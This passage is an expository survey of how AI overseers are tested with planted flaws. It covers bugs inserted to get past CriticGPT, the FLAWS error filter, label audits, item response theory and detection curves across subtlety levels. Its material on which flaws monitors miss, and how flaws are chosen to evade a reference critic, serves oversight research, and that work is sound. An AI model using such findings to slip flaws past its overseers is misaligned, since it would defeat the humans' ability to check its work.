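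Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges can catch such omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and a version with one error. The inserter removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202. The judge read the transcript of the consultation and scored each note. Fox and colleagues counted how often the flawed note got the lower score, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 on this measure, but would score 0 on paired discrimination as defined earlier.

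Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Asking explicitly about missing information, pooling eight answers and automatically optimising the prompt all helped little. These judges could not reason before answering. When one was allowed to, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also improved on added and altered content, so the gap remained.

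Changing the task worked better. The system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which is easier than working out what might be missing. This method scored 0.79 on a held-out set of omissions, compared with between 0.53 and 0.65 for the best ordinary judge. Even so, the most sensitive practical method flagged only 37% of notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6% of clean notes.

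It is less clear that omissions are especially hard for people. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* argues that they are, because a clinician has to reconstruct the consultation from memory to notice a gap and may trust the draft too much. This is plausible but not a measurement. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier planted-error study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Checking messages is a different task from checking clinical notes, so the comparison is loose. If the finding carries over, a test with many deletions will make AI overseers look worse relative to people than a test with many insertions.

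### When the easy errors are the ones reviewers miss

Whoever plants a flaw can misjudge how subtle it is. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and pure mathematics. They separated "surface" errors, which a reader should be able to catch within a single equation, from three kinds they expected to need more context.

- **Surface:** a plus becomes a minus, or 0.5 becomes 0.25.
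- **Claim:** "lower error means better predictions" becomes "higher error means better predictions".
- **Logic:** a proof covers only positive numbers but draws a conclusion about all numbers.
- **Experimental:** the researchers repeat an experiment and report only the best run.

The table gives the share of errors caught in the 24 papers used to test the strongest models. Both columns show results for GPT-5.5. In the first, the model read each paper once with a single prompt. In the second, it ran inside OpenAIReview, a system that goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims.

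| Type of error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Logic | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Experimental | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| All | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The reviewers missed the surface errors most often. One likely reason is that many of the other errors can be spotted with little context. For example, anyone who knows statistics can tell, without reading the rest of the paper, that higher error doesn't mean better predictions. The researchers' checks also removed surface edits that looked like typos and kept those that conflicted with another part of the paper, so the remaining surface errors may be easy to read but hard to recognise as wrong without looking elsewhere.

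The reviewers may also have noticed some of the wrong signs and dismissed them as typos, but the data don't show whether they did. Whatever the explanation, an experimenter who had labelled the surface errors "easy" and the experimental ones "hard" would have ranked them backwards for these reviewers.

The running summary helped with errors in prose but hardly with errors in equations. Results also varied by subject, with OpenAIReview catching 92% of the errors in econometrics papers and 46% of those in computational complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science. So "one wrong symbol in an equation" isn't a fixed level of difficulty, even for a single system.

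### Flaws that are not flaws

When an inserter removes the clues to an error, it may remove the error too. The new sentence may be true or merely debatable, so an overseer that doesn't flag it has done nothing wrong but is still scored as missing a flaw. Suppose an inserter writes 20 flaws for the hardest level, 8 are not really errors, and the overseer finds 4 of the other 12. Its measured detection rate will be 20%, although it found a third of the real flaws. The problem is likely to be worst at the hardest level, where the inserter has removed the most clues.

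Litvak's deleted disclosure statement may be an example. He argues that a careful reviewer would certainly ask whether the researchers had left out any measures. But plenty of sound psychology papers never had such a statement, and a reviewer who always asked would be asking for something many journals don't require. The paper is less informative without the statement, but I'm not sure it is wrong.

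Experimenters use several kinds of check to remove false flaws, and the cheapest are mechanical. Nguyen and colleagues had a program reject any edit that left the text unchanged, overlapped another edit or broke the formatting. A second AI model, from a different company than the inserter, then answered four yes-or-no questions about each remaining edit:

1. Is the altered passage well formed?
2. Is there something definite to judge it against?
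3. Does the edit contradict that evidence?
4. Is the change merely cosmetic?

A fixed rule turned the answers into a decision to keep or reject the edit.

One of the researchers then audited 40 of the errors that had passed, ten of each type, and judged 33 to be valid, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. Claim errors were valid least often (7 of 10), followed by surface errors (8) and logic and experimental errors (9 each). Some of the doubtful cases made statements that nothing in the paper clearly contradicted, and an overseer was arguably right to ignore these. Others were garbled, such as an edit to part of the number 5 × 10⁻⁶ that left two exponents in a row. A garbled number may be too easy to notice, so invalid flaws can raise a detection rate as well as lower it.

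An AI check can fail to remove unsuitable planted errors. Xi and colleagues asked a fresh copy of the model that inserted the errors whether the wording of each one made it obvious or merely drew attention to a limitation the paper already had. The model rejected fewer than 1% of the errors. People later examined a sample from the finished set and accepted 53 of 59 errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 written by GPT-5. Most of the errors they rejected either restated the paper's assumptions or pointed out existing limitations, which the check was meant to screen out.

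Omissions need a separate check because important facts often appear more than once. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the inserter tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models from different companies approved only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or because the note no longer read naturally. If test designers delete one sentence and assume the fact is gone, many of the facts they count as omitted will still be in the text.

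Fox and colleagues also kept some notes in which the fact survived elsewhere, and graded them by how much of it survived. The best of their eight judges scored 0.69 when nothing was left, 0.61 with a fragment and 0.53, close to guessing, with a full restatement. The falling scores could reflect increasing subtlety, but a note that still contains the fact is arguably not deficient, so the judge may have been right not to flag it.

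Fox and colleagues respond that in 55 of 61 such cases the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a reader looking up allergies, for example, might not see it. However, in 37 of the 61 it was in the doctor's assessment and plan, so someone who read the whole note would usually find it. Whether these are flaws depends on how people use the note. An experimenter who includes them should report them separately, as Fox and colleagues do.

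Expert audits are the most reliable of these checks but also the slowest, so they usually cover only a sample. They show whether a flaw is real, but not how hard it is to find. The auditor of Nguyen and colleagues' errors saw the original passage, the altered one and an explanation of what was wrong, which makes it hard to judge how difficult the error would have been to spot. Eight of the 10 surface errors passed the audit, even though reviewers missed more than half of that type. A subtlety label is a prediction of how hard overseers will find it to notice a flaw, so it can be tested only on overseers who don't know the flaw is there.

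## Choosing hard flaws by testing them on a reference overseer

Experimenters can avoid guessing how hard a flaw is by writing many flaws, running a reference overseer on all of them and keeping the ones it misses. This method needs no theory of what makes a flaw subtle, so it avoids mistakes like labelling wrong signs in equations "easy" when reviewers miss most of them. But some of the flaws it keeps are hard only for the reference overseer, some were missed once by chance, and some aren't actually flaws.

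### How OpenAI's contractors wrote bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used this method in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* to train and test CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for criticising code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors explained each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and these explanations served as the answer key.

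The contractors also had to try each bug on an AI critic and check that the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the critics and the researchers. They updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors wrote many bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

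A clumsy edit might leave obvious traces, so the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, and performance rose smoothly with model size. This rules out obvious traces, but a large classifier that succeeds may be detecting either the bug or subtler signs of editing. The classifiers also predicted poorly which bugs critics would catch. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time.

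McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with bugs that human raters had already caught in ChatGPT's answers during ordinary training work. The inserted bugs were more severe on average. They were also harder for people to find, partly because the other set included only bugs that a person had noticed. If the two sets were pooled, people would therefore appear to miss severe bugs more often, even if severity had no effect on detection.

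CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on bugs people had caught, because it learned from training on inserted bugs not to report kinds of error that contractors rarely planted.

Both models caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. The rule should have given the reviewers an advantage, because contractors were choosing bugs that an AI had missed, and this makes the models' lead more convincing.

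### What the one-in-three rule does

Suppose the critic catches a given bug with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It catches the bug all three times with probability *p*³, so the bug survives with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time survives 27% of the time, and one that it catches 30% of the time survives 97% of the time.

If the contractors write equal numbers of both kinds, the critic's average catch rate is 0.60 before the filter. Among the survivors it is:

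(0.271 × 0.9 + 0.973 × 0.3) / (0.271 + 0.973) ≈ 0.43

The table compares this with stricter rules.

| Keep the bug if the critic | Survival at *p* = 0.9 | Survival at *p* = 0.3 | Average catch rate of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| does anything (no filter) | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| misses it at least once in three attempts | 27% | 97% | 0.43 |
| misses it in a single attempt | 10% | 70% | 0.38 |
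| misses it in all three attempts | 0.1% | 34% | 0.30 |

The one-in-three rule is more lenient than a single attempt because it gives the critic three chances to fail. But contractors who watched the critic's attempts could also see what it tended to overlook and write their next bug accordingly, which this comparison doesn't account for.

### The FLAWS filter

When Xi and colleagues built FLAWS, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each write errors for the same 623 machine-learning papers. Each model also acted as the reference overseer for its own errors. The table shows how many errors were left after each stage.

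| Stage | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Model accepts the error as valid | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Model judges that the error is not too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Program finds the passage to replace | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Model searches the altered paper and misses the error | 1,560 | 632 |
| Altered paper compiles to a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |

In the third stage, the model saw the error with its explanation and guessed whether it was too easy. GPT-5 rejected 81% of its own errors and Gemini rejected 16% of its own. In the fifth stage, Xi and colleagues gave a fresh copy of the model the altered paper, told it that the paper contained an error that broke one of its claims, and asked it to find the error. They discarded the errors it found, which were 47% of those that reached this stage for Gemini and 53% for GPT-5. They then kept one error per paper, which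 left 448 written by Gemini and 265 by GPT-5.

Five models from 2025 searched the finished set, and each could list up to ten suspect passages per paper.

| Overseer | Errors written by Gemini | Errors written by GPT-5 | All 713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% | 21.5% |
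| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% | 19.8% |

If only the top-ranked passage counts, the rates for the whole set fall to 5–9%. List length explains some of the gaps in the table, since GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically listed nine passages while the others listed four or five.

All five models did worse on GPT-5's errors. Xi and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-5 wrote subtler errors or filtered out more of the easy ones. The large difference in rejections at the third stage makes the second explanation plausible.

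### Hard for one overseer, for a while

A flaw that one overseer misses may be easy for another. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters on four tests of language understanding. The tests contained ordinary questions rather than planted flaws, but the filter was similar. For each of 18 models, the researchers removed the questions that were easy for it and tested all 18 on the rest.

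Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered it. But the models' ranking changed with the choice of filter. Nearly every model also fell several places in the ranking on the test it had filtered, and none rose.

FLAWS doesn't show this penalty clearly. Xi and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each overseer a strength and each inserter's errors a difficulty, leaving out the pairings in which one model did both jobs. By its estimates, GPT-5 should find about 33% of its own errors and Gemini about 20%. The two models found 31% and 23%. Perhaps the models mostly struggle with the same errors, or a model may recognise its own kind of mistake more easily, which would offset the penalty. Phang and colleagues also used a much harsher filter,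 which removed questions over many rounds.

Difficulty measured this way also goes out of date. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that FLAWS is a fixed set that may become too easy for newer models. Their process can make new errors, but it kept only 5% of those GPT-5 wrote, so updating the set takes many attempts. A flaw labelled "hard" should therefore come with the name, version and date of the overseer that missed it. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring a test's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

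### Flaws that pass by luck

In the example with equal numbers of easy and hard bugs, about a fifth of the bugs that survive the one-in-three rule are bugs the critic catches nine times in ten. They passed because the critic happened to miss them once, and it will probably catch them next time. A reference overseer therefore does better on a retest than it did on the same bugs during selection.

The retest in FLAWS shows such a rise. Each model had missed all of its own errors that survived the filter, so its detection rate on them started at zero. When the models searched for these errors again in the finished benchmark, Gemini found 23% and GPT-5 found 31%. Luck doesn't explain all of this, because the models now read PDFs instead of source text and the scoring was more generous. Even so, these rates suggest that running the filter again might have removed many more errors. Xi and colleagues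 ran it only once because they expected repeat runs to remove few.

Luck matters less when an overseer gives the same answer every time. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested AI reviewers on short pieces of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Three of the models judged each piece five times, and all five verdicts agreed in 93% to 94% of cases. An overseer's results probably vary more from run to run when it searches a long paper than when it gives a yes-or-no verdict on a few dozen lines. In either case, the solution is to select flaws with one set of attempts and measure their difficulty with a new set.

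### Bad labels collect among the survivors

If a filter keeps the planted flaws that the overseer misses, the ones that aren't really flaws are more likely to get through than real ones, because a good overseer rarely reports them.

Suppose an inserter writes 2,000 flaws, of which 100 (5%) are invalid. The reference overseer flags 5% of the invalid ones and 90% of the valid ones, so it misses 95 invalid flaws and 190 valid ones. A third of the missed items are invalid, compared with 5% of the original set. This share rises as overseers improve. If the overseer flags 99% of the valid flaws, it misses only 19 of them, and 83% of the missed items are invalid.

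A stricter rule also makes it worse. If the experimenter keeps only flaws that the first overseer misses in three independent attempts, about 2 valid flaws and 86 invalid ones remain. (This assumes that every valid flaw is equally easy, so a set that contained some very hard flaws would come out better.)

Mahmud's benchmark began with 120 pairs of Verilog modules, each with a correct version and a faulty one. Most of the faults were errors that code-writing models made naturally, and engineers planted the rest. A module counted as faulty if it failed a test in simulation. Twelve AI models then reviewed the modules without running them.

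After the models had finished, Mahmud examined modules that had narrowly failed the simulation. Six of them had sound logic. Three had failed because of how the simulator treats the first instant, before the clock starts, and three because they contained an explicit delay that made the right answer arrive too late for the test. The benchmark recorded a missed bug when a reviewer rightly called one of these modules correct.

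The six modules, 5% of the items, accounted for half of the missed bugs across all the models (59 of 118). The models "missed" the bugs in these modules in 82% of verdicts, compared with 4% for the other 114.

The bad labels had also created an apparent blind spot. Ten of the faulty modules came from a specially trained code generator, and most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of its bugs. Three of those ten were the modules with delays. Once Mahmud removed them, nine of the twelve reviewers missed none of the bugs in the other seven. Even in the cleaned set, the only module that all twelve reviewers judged wrongly had a specification that didn't match its reference solution.

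Mahmud reports results with and without the six pairs, so readers can see how much the audit changed them. Experimenters should audit a sample of the caught flaws as well as the missed ones. If they check only missed flaws, every invalid flaw they remove will raise the detection rate, while invalid flaws that overseers happened to flag will stay in and give the overseers undeserved credit.

Disputed labels can collect in the same way. In two of the tests that Phang and colleagues filtered, five people had labelled each question. The stronger the filtering model, the less those people had agreed on the remaining questions. Some of these questions may be valid but easy to get wrong, so disagreement is a reason to check an item but doesn't prove that its label is wrong.

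### A hard subset and its warning

Mahmud also made a hard subset, consisting of the 22 pairs in the cleaned set for which at least six of the twelve models misjudged one or both versions. The models averaged 86% accuracy on the full set and 67% on the hard subset. The best reviewer judged both versions correctly in 77% of the hard pairs.

Mahmud warns that the subset is a target for future models and not a fair estimate for the twelve models used to select it, because each model's own mistakes helped decide which pairs went in. For example, one version of Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four bugs in the full set of 114, and all four are in the subset, so its miss rate rises from 3.5% to 18.2% without any new mistakes.

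On average, the models caught 88% of the bugs in the "hard" subset but also rejected 55% of the correct modules, so these pairs are difficult mostly because the correct versions look wrong, not because the bugs are subtle. To get a set of subtle flaws, an experimenter has to select on missed flaws alone and treat false alarms on the clean controls separately.

### Estimating difficulty from many overseers

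With only one reference overseer, a valid but very hard flaw and an invalid one look the same, because the overseer misses both. Testing overseers of varying strength can help tell them apart, since strong overseers should catch a hard but real flaw more often than weak ones do, and may flag an invalid one less often.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, turns this idea into a statistical model. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the full table of right and wrong answers. For planted flaws, the overseers are the test-takers and the flaws are the questions. The simplest version, called the Rasch model, is:

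P(overseer catches flaw) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the overseer's ability and b is the flaw's difficulty. An overseer whose ability equals the flaw's difficulty catches it half the time. An overseer two units above the difficulty catches it 88% of the time, and one two units below catches it 12% of the time. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies the method to AI models that mark students' answers, which is close to the overseer's job.

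Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a fuller version to look for wrong labels:

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The added parameter *a* measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, *c* is the success rate of a very weak model, and *d* is the success rate of an extremely strong one. For a hard item with a correct label, *d* should be close to 1. A low *d* means that even the best models' answers often differ from the label.

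Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions. They fitted each question's curve once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0, and flagged the question if the curve with *d* set to 0 fitted better. GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels, based on assessments from several strong models, so this check is not independent of the disagreement that caused the flags.

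In one of the benchmarks, models choose between a sound response and a version with planted factual errors. The method flagged 15% of the "easy" pairs, 13% of the "normal" ones and 32% of the "hard" ones. In one common design, the sound response is deliberately short and the flawed one detailed, so a judge may prefer the flawed one because it is fuller. But strong models could also be choosing a plausible wrong answer, in which case the label is right. Land and Bikel say these two cases can't be distinguished using the answers alone, so they treat the flagged items as a list for people to review.

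The method also rests on several assumptions, which planted-flaw tests can easily break.

It assumes that a single ability explains performance on every item. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tests this assumption on planning tasks and reports evidence of two separate abilities. Overseers may have several abilities too, since Litvak's weaker reviewing systems caught errors that the best one missed. If so, a single difficulty score per flaw would hide the differences between those abilities.

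The method also assumes that, among models of equal ability, catching one flaw doesn't make catching another more or less likely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this fails when items share some other factor. Two flaws in the same paper, for example, share its subject, length and notation. The models aren't independent of each other either, because many have similar training data. Land and Bikel left out models with nearly identical answers, but say that their 114 models still amount to fewer than 114 independent test-takers.

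Difficulty scores are also relative. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so scores from two studies can't be compared unless the studies share some flaws or overseers. A scale built from AI models may not suit people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) examines this by fitting the Rasch model and checking whether the same items are unexpectedly hard for AI judges and human annotators.

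The biggest practical obstacle is having too few overseers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the precision of an item's estimated difficulty depends mainly on the number of test-takers, and that there may be few distinct models compared with the number of items. Running the same model again doesn't help much, since it is still one test-taker. Land and Bikel's results held up with half of their models and got gradually worse below that. Most planted-flaw tests have about a dozen overseers, which is too few to estimate several numbers for each flaw.

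With so few, it is more realistic to estimate one difficulty for each group of flaws. Xi and colleagues did this for FLAWS, fitting a statistical model with one strength for each overseer and one difficulty for each inserter's whole set of errors. An experimenter could likewise estimate one difficulty for each subtlety level. This would test whether the "hard" level is harder than the "easy" one, but it wouldn't show which flaws in the "hard" level are misplaced.

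## Reading detection rates across levels of subtlety

Once every planted flaw has a subtlety level, an experimenter can calculate a detection rate for each level. Plotting the rates against the levels gives the detection curve. The curve normally starts high, because the overseer reports nearly all the obvious flaws, and falls as the flaws get harder to see.

Researchers who study perception have long used curves of this kind. They show a person a faint pattern many times at each of several strengths and plot how often the person sees it. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give a standard formula for the result. Turned round so that the rate falls as a flaw gets subtler, and with a logistic curve in the middle, it becomes:

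d(s) = g + (1 − g − l) / (1 + exp((s − s₀)/k))

- *d(s)* is the detection rate at subtlety *s*.
- *g* is the rate of lucky hits, meaning the share of flaws the overseer gets credit for even when they are too subtle for it to see.
- *l* is the lapse rate, the share of flaws it misses however obvious they are.
- *s₀* is the midpoint, where the rate is halfway between its upper and lower limits.
- *k* is the spread. A small *k* makes the curve drop steeply around the midpoint.

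With g = 0.05, l = 0.02, s₀ = 2 and k = 0.5, the detection rate at level 1 is 0.05 + 0.93 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.87. At level 2 it is 0.05 + 0.93/2, or about 0.52, and at level 3 it is about 0.16. The rate stays between 0.05 and 0.98 at every level.

The source of lucky hits depends on the task. If an overseer gives a yes-or-no verdict on each item and flags 30% of the clean controls, it will probably also flag about 30% of the items whose flaws it can't see, so the false-alarm rate is a fair estimate of *g*. If it has to pick which of two items is sound, guessing gives *g* = 0.5. In a written review, a stray complaint rarely matches the planted flaw, but generous scoring can still produce lucky hits. In the peer-review test by Zubeldia and colleagues, one of the researchers checked 132 of the AI panel's decisions without seeing its verdicts and agreed with 127. In the other five, the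 panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

Even rare lapses can spoil the fit if the formula leaves them out. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who completes six blocks of about 50 trials and makes no mistakes at the highest strength until the last trial, when the observer blinks and guesses wrong. The score at that strength drops from 100% to 98%. If the formula allows no lapses, this one mistake cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, but if it allows a small lapse rate, the slope is 1.062. Wichmann and Hill also warn that the fitted lapse rate can come out far too high when the experiment has no easy trials, which is a good reason to plant some very obvious flaws.

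### Why three labels do not fix the slope

Most planted-flaw tests that grade subtlety have about three levels, and three detection rates can't determine the curve's four parameters. The curve above gives rates of 0.87, 0.52 and 0.16. A curve with no lucky hits, no lapses, a midpoint of 2.03 and a spread of 0.56 gives 0.86, 0.51 and 0.15. With 60 flaws at each level, chance typically moves a rate near one half by about six percentage points, so an experimenter couldn't tell the two curves apart.

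The levels also have no units, so an experimenter who labels flaws "clear" and "subtle" knows their order but not how far apart they are. A perception researcher, by contrast, can measure that one light is twice as strong as another. If the subtle flaws belong at 4 on the scale instead of 3, the detection rate drops from 0.52 to 0.16 over two units instead of one, and the curve there is half as steep.

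Some conclusions don't depend on where the levels belong on the scale. If two overseers review the same flaws, a reader can still tell which one did better at each level and whether their detection curves cross. But a finding such as "detection falls 36 points per level" applies only to the test that produced it.

### 357 errors in 30 papers

Zubeldia and colleagues compared their test with eleven earlier AI reviewing systems and benchmarks and found that none had graded errors by level. They planted four types of error at three levels, which they call subtle, clear and blatant.

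| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A quoted result of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | Observations of gas clouds become "simulations" | A cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Numerics | 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract only | A 13-hour job sped up 200 times takes 6 minutes instead of 4 | 14 galaxies become 140 in the abstract only |
| Mathematics | A coefficient of 2 becomes 4 | A sum becomes a product | A quantity with units is added to one without |
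| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | An "expanding phase" becomes a "contracting phase" | The abstract contradicts the body |

Each paper had three altered copies with one error of each type, and every combination of type and level appeared exactly once across the copies. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematics errors, so the total was 357 errors instead of 360. The level of each error was drawn independently of the others in the same copy, which let the researchers check whether a blatant error distracts reviewers from the others. It didn't seem to, since reviewers caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. Because every copy had four errors, it is unknown whether having other errors nearby matters at all.

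The twelve reviewers included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each tested with both a one-sentence prompt and a 978-line prompt. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, was also tested with both. The others were SKEPTHICAL, a Stanford reviewing service that the researchers ran only on the astrophysics papers, and two small open models trained for reviewing.

Averaged over the four error types, the detection rate rose from subtle to blatant errors for almost every system. The three strongest systems (SKEPTHICAL, plus GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with the long instructions) caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. The two small open models caught less than 5% of the blatant ones. The systems ranked in nearly the same order at every level.

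The table gives overall results for some of them. "False" is the share of a reviewer's complaints about clean papers that were clearly wrong. The short checklist (471 words) was an experiment outside the main twelve.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics: caught | Astrophysics: false | Machine learning: caught | Machine learning: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
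| GPT-5.5, short checklist | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 7.4% | 34.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 22.7% |

The prompt made a very large difference to Claude Code. On the astrophysics papers, it just read the paper and replied when given a one-sentence request, but with the long instructions it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers' numbers and formulas. On the same papers, the checklist raised GPT-5.5's detection rate by 8 points but also doubled the share of its complaints that were false, which is a reason to read false alarms alongside a detection curve.

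### Levels that mean different things for different errors

Zubeldia and colleagues tried to make the three levels comparable within each type of error but not between types. Their results show how much this distinction matters. The table averages over all reviewers except the two small open models.

| Field and type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
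| Astrophysics: numerics | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Astrophysics: mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
| Astrophysics: general | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| Machine learning: citations | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Machine learning: numerics | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Machine learning: mathematics | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| Machine learning: general | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

In astrophysics, reviewers caught subtle numerical errors more than twice as often as blatant citation errors, probably because most of them never opened the cited paper, so even a citation that reversed its conclusion could look correct. The formula would give a lapse rate of about 75%. Wichmann and Hill take a rate above 6% as a sign that the observer needs "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement", but here the problem is missing evidence. SKEPTHICAL, which downloads the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation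 errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%.

A test's detection rate could rise with subtlety if its blatant flaws were mostly citation errors and its subtle ones mostly numerical errors. The balanced design prevents this in the averages, but a single curve over all flaw types still combines four different scales.

For general errors, the subtle level was easier to detect than the clear one in both fields. The subtle errors were typos and similar slips, which a careful reader sees at once, while the clear ones included contradictions between a paper's methods and results. The researchers, who call the three levels "severity", had graded the errors partly by how much they matter. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that detection rose reliably from subtle to blatant only for citations in astrophysics, but for every type except general errors in machine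 learning.

The same label can also mean something different in another field. With the long instructions, the three general-purpose models caught 17% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47% of those in machine learning. A reader familiar with the field could reject 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors without opening the cited paper, but only 4 of the 45 astrophysics errors. Zubeldia and colleagues calculate that this difference explains about a quarter of the gap in detection rates. The rest is probably because the models know the machine-learning literature better.

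### Ceilings, floors and crossings

A detection rate averaged over all subtlety levels doesn't show at which levels an overseer fails. Overseers A and B in this example are hypothetical, and they are not the pair from the earlier example about false alarms.

| Overseer | Obvious | Middling | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Overseer A is better on obvious and middling flaws, and overseer B is much better on subtle ones, so their detection curves cross. A test with no subtle flaws would favour A at every level. When a test includes all three levels, the proportion of flaws at each level determines which overseer has the higher average. A suits someone who wants to catch careless mistakes cheaply, but B is the better choice for someone worried about well-hidden errors.

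The peer-review data show no such crossing, since the ranking of systems hardly changed between levels. The ranking did change between types of error. In astrophysics, Claude Code with the long instructions caught 91% of the numerical errors and SKEPTHICAL caught 80%, but SKEPTHICAL was 20 percentage points ahead on citation errors. SKEPTHICAL was hardly more likely to miss the numerical errors that Claude Code missed than the ones that Claude Code caught. Experimenters expect the flaws within a level to be about equally hard to detect, but these two reviewers evidently found different ones hard.

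A detection rate can't go above 100% or below zero, and near either limit a test can't show much difference between overseers. Suppose an aid moves the midpoint of the curve at the start of this section from 2 to 2.5, so that the overseer detects flaws half a level subtler at the same rate as before. Although this shift is the same at every level, the measured gain in detection rate is smaller at levels where the rate is close to either limit.

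| Subtlety level | Without the aid | With the aid | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 3 |

An experimenter who tested only level 0 or only level 4 would probably conclude that the aid does nothing. The first version of Litvak's peer-review benchmark had this problem because its flaws were so easy that general-purpose models caught nearly everything. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence request caught every blatant numerical error in both fields, but only 42% of the subtle ones in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. The two small open models caught almost nothing at any level, which shows that they are poor reviewers but not which errors are harder for them.

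*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes similar limits when the overseer's ability varies instead of the task's difficulty. In the paper's model, skill at a particular task stays flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rises linearly and levels off. For example, a toddler never wins at chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. On either plateau, comparing a slightly better player with a slightly worse one gives no information.

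Small samples can also make curves cross by chance. Each reviewer in the peer-review test was given 15 errors of each type at each level in each field, so a curve for one reviewer and one type can easily be off by 20 percentage points. The researchers therefore pooled reviewers to test for trends.

### When an aid to oversight stops helping

An early test of AI critics shows how much the difficulty of the material can affect how useful an aid appears. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that their AI critics beat human reviewers on inserted bugs. They also tried the critics on programming-contest problems, where a problem's own tests can settle whether a solution is right. They picked problems that were hard for ChatGPT, sampled many solutions and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. An early critic model wrote one critique of each solution. Contractors then had 20 minutes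 to pick the correct solution, without running any code.

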